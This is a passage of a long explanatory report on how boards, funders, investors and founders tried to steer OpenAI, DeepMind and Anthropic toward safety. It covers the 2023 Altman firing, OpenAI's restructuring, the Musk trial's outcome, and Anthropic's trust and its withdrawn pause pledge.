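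Brockman's private diary from late 2017 became evidence in Musk's lawsuit. In it, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that the founders' commitment to the nonprofit would have been a lie if, three months later, they turned it into a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the diary out of context. The entries are still good evidence that Brockman saw the conflict between the founders' promises and their plans, because he wrote them for himself, but they don't prove that he had decided to deceive anyone. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", since its duty should be to humanity.

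Fourteen months later OpenAI announced a compromise, a "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit would control. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and about $13 billion in total over the following years.

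On paper the board had become more powerful, because it now controlled a company as well as a charity. In October 2022 someone at OpenAI, evidently Altman, drafted a reply to a complaint from Musk. The draft defended the capped-profit structure partly by saying that the board could "cancel all equity if needed for safety". But the same structure had given employees equity for the first time, so cancelling it would take money from the people the lab could not run without.

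Karnofsky left the board in 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had just co-founded Anthropic, so staying would almost certainly have created a conflict of interest. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and studied AI policy at Georgetown University, joined that September.

### Five days in November 2023

At the start of 2023 OpenAI had nine directors. Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd all left during the year, and the other six couldn't agree on replacements. Those six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

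Those four could outvote Altman and Brockman on a board of six, but would have needed a fifth vote on a board of nine. Sutskever said in a sworn deposition in 2025 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. So the board's power to act depended on a few resignations unrelated to the plan to remove Altman, and on executives willing to inform on him.

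| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive. Brockman loses his place as chairman and resigns. |
| 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. |
| 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 staff threaten to follow them. |
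| 21 November | The two sides agree on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board, and D'Angelo stays. |

The directors told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. At the 2026 trial, former directors testified that they had removed him over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Under cross-examination, Altman said he believed he was completely trustworthy and acknowledged that he had heard people call him a liar.

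A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Candour matters a great deal to safety because directors who meet a few times a year know mainly what managers choose to tell them, and they can't refuse consent to something they haven't heard about. If Altman did mislead the board, every safeguard that depended on the board was weaker than it looked.

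### Why the power to dismiss him wasn't enough

A board can vote to remove a chief executive, but it also needs the staff to keep working for the next one. Most of OpenAI's staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. At that price, an employee with 0.01% of the company could sell shares worth $8.6 million, but those shares might be worth nothing if OpenAI collapsed.

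Microsoft's offer let employees threaten to leave without risking unemployment, and it changed what the directors could achieve by refusing to give in. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said his company had the rights, the people and the computing power to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared.

Suppose the directors valued OpenAI keeping its staff without Altman at 10, his return with a new board at 4, and the staff scattering among many companies at 3, since that would at least slow the leading lab. If *p* is the chance that the staff would stay without him, refusing to bring him back is worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is more than 4 when *p* is above about 14%. Now suppose that staff who left would instead move to Microsoft together and continue the same work outside the nonprofit's control, which the directors value at 0. Refusing is then worth only 10*p*, so *p* has to be above 40%.

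More than 90% of the staff had signed the letter, so the directors could easily have thought *p* was below 40%. But signing carried little risk, especially once most colleagues had signed, and nobody knows how many people would have gone to Microsoft.

Toner was apparently willing to risk OpenAI's destruction. According to Sutskever's deposition, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. This was a reasonable reading of the Charter, since OpenAI had put its duty to humanity above its own survival. But it was unlikely to win over 770 people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Sutskever himself signed the staff letter and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

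Not every employee signed for money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a secondhand account of her testimony published on SarkariForms. If that account is right, Microsoft's offer influenced even some employees who shared the board's worries.

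The board's silence made this worse. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who wouldn't explain their decision. The directors may have had good reasons to say little, such as legal risk and a wish to protect the executives who had given them information. But Altman had been back for months by the time former directors explained the firing in detail. A fuller explanation on the first day might have kept some of the staff neutral, though they would still have had a financial interest in the share sale.

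Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that a company's self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their experience supports that claim, but it is the experience of one inexperienced board with a weak plan. A board that had prepared its evidence, spoken to Microsoft beforehand and chosen a successor the staff liked would have had a better chance, though it would still have needed the cooperation of people who stood to lose money.

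### The safety researchers leave

In July 2023, before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

As worded, the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not 20% of whatever it would have later. If OpenAI's computing power tripled, the same amount would be less than 7% of the total. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the 20%.

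Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led the work and had little to gain by saying this, although he soon joined Anthropic. Managers had made the promise, and OpenAI's founding rules did not oblige them to keep it.

The same month, journalists discovered that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign even though the shares were most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat. Until then, it could use shares to discourage former insiders from warning the public. The prospect of selling shares had similarly helped Altman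 in November.

In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded a team that advised it on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Campbell, a member of the team, left soon afterwards. She testified on the eighth day of the 2026 trial, as did a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reports that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Musk's lawyers called Campbell, so her views may not have been typical of employees, but the departures are not in dispute.

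### What the attorneys general saved

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent the proceeds on charity. Former employees wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it operates, asking them to block the plan. Both officials supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them at least not to object.

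After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in control. It completed a revised restructuring that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

| | Under the 2019 structure | Agreed in October 2025 |
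|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board runs the company | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap |
| Safety decisions | The Charter comes before profit | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission |
| Power to stop a release | The board | The board, and a Foundation committee on safety and security |
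| Deciding that AGI has arrived | The board alone | OpenAI, subject to checking by an outside panel |

The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can observe the company's board but is not a director. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of important changes to its governance.

This was a partial success for people who had wanted founding rules to restrain the lab. The nonprofit gave up the caps on profit, which could have been worth an enormous amount if OpenAI built AGI. It kept its control, mainly because the legal form the founders chose in 2015 gave two public officials a say. Outsiders and former insiders achieved more through charity law in 2025 than the board had through its vote in 2023.

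The new arrangement has an obvious weakness. When it began, everyone on the company's board also sat on the Foundation's board, so mostly the same people ran the company and supervised it. The attorneys general required a little more separation within a year. The Foundation also owns shares in the company worth many billions of dollars, so the charity has a financial reason to want the company to grow.

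OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a weak test of the committee because Altman supported slowing down. A stronger test would be the committee refusing a release that he wanted.

### What the trial decided

Musk asked a court to rule that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Fortune (2026), his November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but only two were left when the trial began in April 2026, after he dropped his fraud accusations. The remaining claims were that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that the defendants had been unjustly enriched, meaning they had profited from his donations in a way the law should undo.

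Musk argued that he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and publish its technology. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations came without conditions (The Decoder (2026)).

The jury never reached that question because it found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so the harm had to date from after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the same cut-off dates. Musk said he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually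 Ruled On The Merits'*.

His own emails made that harder to believe. OpenAI had sent him its announcement of the capped-profit company before publishing it in March 2019, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company. In his favour, the nonprofit still fully controlled that company, and a donor could reasonably accept the 2019 structure but object to what came later. Schrager, a journalist at the Daily Journal, reports that the judge had twice decided that the timing was a genuine dispute of fact for the jury.

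On 18 May the clerk interrupted a witness for Musk to announce the nine jurors' unanimous verdict. The witness had been arguing that Musk's $38 million in donations accounted for $134 billion of OpenAI's value, about 3,500 times as much. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public (2026)).

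The trial's evidence was more useful than its verdict. Altman's critics from inside the company gave their accounts under oath. Toner testified that the original mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News, and Axios reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. These three are more convincing than Musk, who runs a competitor, because they had worked closely with Altman and had a low opinion of his candour well before Musk sued.

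Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal. Because other parts of his lawsuit are still open, he first needs either a separate final judgment on the claims he lost or the end of the whole case. He asked for a separate judgment on 19 May, but according to Mondaq, by mid-August the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The appeal that some newspapers reported over the summer is in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Gonzalez Rogers has suggested that an appeal of the verdict would be difficult (Fortune (2026)).

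The claims still before the judge are mostly about competition. Musk claims that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals to shut out rivals such as xAI. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that an order in July could lead to a hearing on these claims, but that the judge is sceptical of them. She has also appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate (*US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, MLex, 2026). A settlement could end the case without a ruling on the mission.

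### What did the board seat achieve?

Whether OpenAI would still be a leading lab is the easiest to answer of the questions Open Philanthropy set itself in 2017. OpenAI did remain a leading lab, and it became far more important than most people expected, so Open Philanthropy had chosen the right organisation to be close to.

It is much harder to tell whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did. Moskovitz has said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. Someone else recalls Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to positive changes she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. These accounts are some evidence of influence, but both come from people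 on the funder's side, one is secondhand, and neither includes details that outsiders could check.

Three public developments from Karnofsky's years on the board are candidates:

- **Alignment research.** OpenAI's safety team developed the method of training models on human feedback, and its members went on to lead safety work at other labs.
- **A precedent for caution.** In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, because it worried about misuse. Many researchers mocked the decision, but it started a discussion about when labs should withhold models.
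- **Rules about governance.** OpenAI wrote the Charter and the 2019 limits on directors' financial interests while Karnofsky was helping to oversee governance.

The board seat probably contributed little to the alignment research. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who led much of it, already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and they would have done similar work without Karnofsky on the board. The seat probably contributed little to GPT-2 either, since Amodei helped lead the team that built it. Karnofsky more plausibly influenced the governance rules, because they fell within his job, but nobody has published a record of who proposed which rules.

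If he did help to write the rules about conflicts of interest, his seat also mattered later. Those rules ensured that most directors held no shares, and three of the four directors who voted against Altman, including Toner, held none. If an ally of Altman had been on the board instead of her, the vote would have been a tie.

Open Philanthropy fared worse on the question of whether it would agree with OpenAI's leaders. The people it knew best at the lab, including Amodei and Christiano, had left by early 2021. Less than three years later, Toner voted to dismiss the chief executive because she didn't trust what he told her. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had expected disagreements about strategy, but it had not planned for a chief executive whom its allies on the board would accuse of misleading them. Weekly visits and friendly argument could do little about that.

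The grant ended in 2020, and Open Philanthropy did not renew it. OpenAI had Microsoft's money by then, so another $30 million would have bought far less influence.

Discussing the grant with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2023, Karnofsky described the board seat as a chance to help with OpenAI's governance at an important early stage. That is a smaller claim than saying the seat would let anyone control the lab, and it fits what happened up to 2021. He was speaking ten months before the board tried to remove Altman, so his assessment doesn't cover the one time the directors used their full power.

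## Did investors and founders steer DeepMind and Anthropic?

Jaan Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, thinks his plan to steer AI labs as an investor failed. DeepMind's founders had little more success steering their company after they sold it to Google. Anthropic's founders still run their lab and have kept at least one expensive promise. But in February 2026 they withdrew a pledge to stop development if their safety measures fell behind.

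### A small stake and a voice

In March 2009 Tallinn spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant and could find no flaws in his argument that AI threatened humanity. He gave money to people working on this risk and began buying shares in companies that might create it. He approached Demis Hassabis at a conference, invested in DeepMind and later joined its board, which made it easier to invest in other AI companies. By 2023 he had about 180 investments, around half a dozen of them in labs doing fundamental AI research. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that he had invested in those labs for influence, not profit.

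Jaan Tallinn wanted to invest "just enough to have a voice" and avoided large stakes because he didn't want to speed the labs up. He also hoped to keep out investors who were indifferent to the dangers of AI, saying "I want to displace money that doesn't care" in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

These aims are hard to combine. Each dollar he invests either replaces a dollar from someone else or adds to the lab's budget. If it replaces one, he hasn't accelerated anything, but the lab didn't need him and has little reason to listen to him. If the lab did need his money, he is paying for faster progress. Displacing a lot of money from indifferent investors would also take a large stake, and he had about 1% of DeepMind.

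A 1% shareholder can't outvote anyone, so Tallinn instead offered not to push founders into, for example, a defence contract they felt uneasy about, even if refusing it meant less profit. He could offer this because he was investing his own money and had no boss, whereas venture capitalists manage other people's money and owe them a return. The Cognitive Revolution reports that founders generally liked this pitch. But it helps only founders who already want to be careful, and gives Tallinn no influence over the others.

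A much larger stake didn't bring control either. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Peter Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2 million for half of DeepMind in the first round (*Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*). Luke Nosek, the partner who had championed the deal, flew to London for board meetings and kept promising that the fund would lead the next round. His partners wanted to know what the product would be. Hassabis thought the question missed the point because AGI would change every product. The fund invested in the third round but backed out of leading it at the last minute.

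The fund's main power was deciding whether to invest again, and its partners were inclined to use it to ask for products. Tallinn hoped to weaken this kind of pressure, but he would have needed to supply much more of the money.

### "Plan A failed"

Anthropic was a better opportunity because its founders shared many of Tallinn's worries. He had met Dario Amodei regularly at OpenAI and offered to fund safety research there, but never did. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, Tallinn contacted him at once and later led Anthropic's first funding round. Semafor reports that he was glad to see a lab focused on safety but also thought, "this is proliferation".

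He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. In April 2026 he told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that he had seen it as a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He argued for appointing Luke Muehlhauser instead, the Open Philanthropy researcher who had reviewed forecasts of AGI in 2016. Muehlhauser joined the board and stayed until May 2024.

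In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Elon Musk signed it. Anthropic and the other labs Tallinn had funded did not, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company never signed petitions. That April, Tallinn told Semafor, "Plan A failed." He complained that people at the labs were worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. He had noticed that when they discussed coordinating, they never said when they would do it.

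The letter was a harsh test of Tallinn's influence, because six months without training would have set a lab back more than almost anything else an investor could ask for. He also told Hsu that the organisers had chosen a six-month limit partly to show that no pause would happen without governments, so they can't have been very surprised when the labs carried on. He still considered Anthropic the most careful lab he had seen, and credited it with holding back its first chatbot to work on safety. But he didn't claim to have caused that delay, and there is no public example of a lab deciding differently because Tallinn owned shares in it.

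By 2026 he had even less influence. Hsu asked him whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. "Not directly," he answered. The board had grown, so each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and events moved so quickly that he found them hard to follow from Estonia. He didn't think he could make any of the companies do something it didn't want to.

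Google's planned investment of up to $40 billion in Anthropic is more than 300 times the size of the round that Tallinn led. An early investor's share of the funding shrinks as a company succeeds, so Tallinn had the least influence when Anthropic's decisions mattered most.

Tallinn has since looked for influence outside the labs. In 2023 he wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The institute spent several years talking to legislators, but he told Hsu that this had made little progress with the current American administration. He now wants to create enough public demand for rules that politicians find it easier to act.

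### What DeepMind's founders got from Google

DeepMind's founders had more bargaining power than Tallinn because Google wanted to buy their company. They used it in 2014 to get Google to agree to the ban on military use and the independent board for AGI. Mustafa Suleyman pressed hardest for the board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

The board met at SpaceX in August 2015 and, Metz and colleagues reported, never met again. Musk attended that meeting and launched a competitor four months later. Google therefore had an obvious reason not to reconvene the same group, but it could have appointed other people.

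Once Google owned all the shares, the founders could enforce the conditions only by going to court or threatening to resign. They soon wanted a stronger position. According to Metz and colleagues, they tried to break away in 2017. Google responded by raising their pay and their staff's, and the founders stayed.

Mallaby's book gives a longer account of these efforts. It draws on more than 30 hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so it is well informed but probably closest to Hassabis's view. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI donor, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind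 go.

In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that DeepMind had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because its leaders thought no single company should control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. OpenAI's founders had much the same fear, and Hassabis was trying to free DeepMind from Google's control while Musk was warning them about him. That doesn't prove Musk wrong, since an independent DeepMind might have left Hassabis with more power.

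Independence would also have been expensive. Mallaby told Ferriss that Google put nearly $10 billion into DeepMind's research in the ten years after the sale. At that average rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about a year. DeepMind would then have needed other investors, who might have asked for products as Founders Fund had.

Google's money protected DeepMind from some commercial pressure. In 2026, OpenAI was testing advertisements and expected to lose $14 billion, while Hassabis told Axios that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" of that kind. But Google also drew DeepMind into its own commercial rivalries. After ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

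According to Tallinn, Hassabis had earlier planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use the lead to make AI safer. Tallinn told Hsu that the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because people and ideas moved between the labs so easily that none stayed far ahead. OpenAI had probably made this plan unworkable before Anthropic started. Still, by leading Anthropic's first funding round, Tallinn helped create another competitor to DeepMind, when Hassabis's plan needed fewer competitors.

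### The promise about military use

For some years, Google's rules supported DeepMind's condition on military use. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms. Some of DeepMind's staff still thought Google was too close to armed forces. Time magazine reported in August 2024 that about 200 of them had signed a letter that May asking Google to end its military contracts.

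Google removed those limits from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In 2026 Google signed a defence agreement.

Google has never published the terms of the 2014 sale, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke them. The condition may have covered only the technology DeepMind had at the time, or it may have expired. By 2025 Hassabis, one of the men who had asked for the condition, was explaining why Google should be free to do military work. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, since Chinese labs were much stronger competitors than in 2014. Either way, the condition depended on founders who were willing to insist on it.

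The others had little power to object. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and later took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind. Tallinn believed that even while Hassabis ran it, he spent much of his effort navigating Google's internal politics.

### Leaving to start again

Anthropic's founders chose to leave OpenAI, which gave them more control than DeepMind's founders had, but accounts of why they left differ. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Metz and colleagues pointed to Amodei's dislike of OpenAI's commercial turn. But Amodei denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

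These accounts overlap more than they conflict. A person can accept a deal with Microsoft and still distrust how OpenAI's leaders will use the money. By Amodei's account, he concluded that he couldn't change OpenAI enough from within, even though he had a senior job and a large group of allies there.

It is harder to establish what Anthropic's founders told its early backers. By one account, they said Anthropic would keep up with the most capable AI but not push the frontier forward. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the first round, reportedly understood this to be the policy. When Claude 3 slightly outperformed GPT-4, some people in AI safety accused the company of breaking its word.

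Anthropic's defenders reply that it never made such a commitment. They say the founders may have described their intentions at the time, and listeners took this for a promise. Anthropic's published statements are consistent with both readings. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress, but this policy did not cover which models it would build or sell.

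A month later, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best AI then available. Anthropic warned in it that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This pitch was incompatible with a promise to stay behind the frontier. If the founders did give early backers that assurance in 2021, it had lapsed within about two years.

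No contract containing such an assurance has become public. An early backer who felt misled could complain or sell shares, but could not stop the release of Claude 3.

### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic's founders wrote some promises into the company's structure. It is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

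The trust holds a special class of shares that pays nothing but carries the right to elect directors. At first it could elect one of the five directors, and over time it would elect three. Those three could outvote the directors chosen by investors and founders and replace the chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

This arrangement is stronger than Tallinn's 1% or Karnofsky's single seat at OpenAI, but it has two weaknesses. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement, so the trust's security depends on how large that majority must be. The trustees must also find directors who will use their power. In May 2024 their first choice, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, joined the board as Muehlhauser left. A year later they chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Both know how to run a large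 company, but neither had worked on AI safety as Muehlhauser had.

The trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management, so nobody knows whether it would prevail in a dispute. It would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors in 2023, who could dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't make the staff work for anyone else. Mallaby told Ferriss that Anthropic's staff are unusually loyal and rarely leave for more money. That loyalty could help the trustees if employees thought Amodei had betrayed the mission, or help Amodei if employees trusted him more than they trusted the trustees.

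### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of danger, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached the next level, the company could not release it or train it further until matching safeguards were in place.

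The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. It added filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft. But the safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic didn't have to choose between keeping its promise and keeping up with competitors.

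Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". His argument makes sense under certain assumptions. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of being the first to build a very dangerous system, and that its system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, compared with 10% for a rival's. A pause would cut its system's risk to 2% but leave Anthropic only a 10% chance of being first.

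| | Chance that Anthropic is first | Risk from Anthropic's system | Risk from a rival's system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic carries on | 40% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Anthropic pauses alone | 10% | 2% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Anthropic pauses and rivals take more care | 10% | 2% | 8% | 7.4% |

On these numbers, pausing alone makes a catastrophe more likely. This result assumes that Anthropic's systems are safer than its rivals' and that rivals would ignore the pause, and Anthropic has an interest in believing both. If the systems were equally dangerous, with a 10% risk each, the overall risk would be 10% if Anthropic carried on and 9.2% if it paused alone. If the pause lowered the risk from rivals' systems to below about 8.7%, pausing would also be safer.

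Anthropic made the original pledge partly to change how rivals behaved, by showing that a leading lab would accept a real limit. Much of that effect depended on Anthropic keeping the pledge even when doing so hurt the company. The founders also had reason to expect competition, because they had left one leading lab to start another. Their 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, but the 2026 version allows it in an ordinary commercial race.

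Chris Painter of METR told Time he worried that danger might now grow gradually, without a single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold provides such a moment even when it is badly placed, because outsiders can see when a company crosses it. The newsletter Transformer titled its February 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

That title turned out to be too strong, since Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later in 2026, though they chose when to stop and for how long. A lab that pauses by choice can be more sensible than one following a rigid rule, but outsiders can't rely on it to pause the next time.

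The pledge was only weakly binding. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and no outside body could object. Founders who control a lab are free to keep or withdraw a promise that an investor could never have enforced.

### Promises that held, and practices that spread

In the same month, Anthropic kept a different promise. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Amodei refused to give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. DeepMind's founders had once asked Google for a similar limit, but unlike Amodei, they no longer had the authority to impose one.

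Anthropic's delay of Claude Mythos that spring is a less clear case. Tallinn called it the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves, because a lab normally gains revenue and investment by releasing its best model quickly. The founders he had backed took part in the decision, but he did not. According to Mallaby, the government then took over much of the decision about who could use the model. Mallaby also told Ferriss that limiting the supply of a powerful model may raise its price, so the delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seemed.

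Other labs copied the form of Anthropic's scaling policy. OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which the risks from their models would be intolerable. Anthropic was the first to adopt such a policy, but it doesn't deserve all the credit, because METR's researchers had been promoting the idea to several labs.

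Exceptions to safety commitments also spread between labs. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge. If each lab promises to be careful only while the others are, one careless lab can release the rest from their promises.

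A law can close part of that gap. With Anthropic's support, California passed one in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own rules. Each company still decides what to put in its framework, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from removing the pledge. But it does stop Anthropic and its rivals from dropping their policies altogether.

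The founders also decide what their researchers work on, which is probably their most reliable form of influence. Anthropic developed a method for training models to follow a written set of principles, which Tallinn considered a breakthrough. The company later moved from listing rules towards explaining its reasons. Mallaby compares the newer document to a letter from a dead parent, for a child to open at 18, with moral dilemmas worked through in detail. The idea is that a model trained on all of human writing can imitate a rule-breaker as easily as a rule-follower, so it needs an example of good character. He thinks Anthropic is in a class of its own here, though the method could be imaginative and still not work.

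Tallinn is less sure that such research does good overall. He told Hsu that many techniques from safety research have also made AI more capable, and that it is much easier to have an effect on AI than to know whether the effect is good. He guessed that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with about $1 trillion on building AI.

He also gave a reason why worried employees may have more power than worried investors. Many of the best researchers take the danger seriously, so a leader who dismisses it has more trouble hiring them. Tallinn saw the huge sums Mark Zuckerberg paid to recruit researchers to Meta as some evidence of this. If he is right, lab leaders can't ignore these researchers' concerns, but leaders who don't believe in the danger also have a reason to talk as if they do.

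## Could the backers have known better at the time?

The backers could have known about some of the problems. By March 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, critics had publicly warned that OpenAI might help careless people build dangerous AI, and that competition was pushing safety aside. But most of their criticism concerned OpenAI's plan to publish its research, a plan it later scaled back. They said much less about what would happen if a nonprofit needed billions from investors, or if its staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

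An objection counts against the backers if it was specific enough to act on, reached them in time, and later proved right. A warning published after the grant can't show that the decision was careless, even if it looks wise now.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

Scott Alexander published the best-known objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch. He imagined people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. They prevent a monopoly by sending the instructions to every household, but nearly everyone is dead within a week.

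Alexander then described two AI developers. "Dr. Good" tests his system for as long as it takes to be sure it is safe, while "Dr. Amoral" just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and put him far enough ahead to win despite the testing. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the testing and switch the machine on, so the most careless developer determines how soon that happens.

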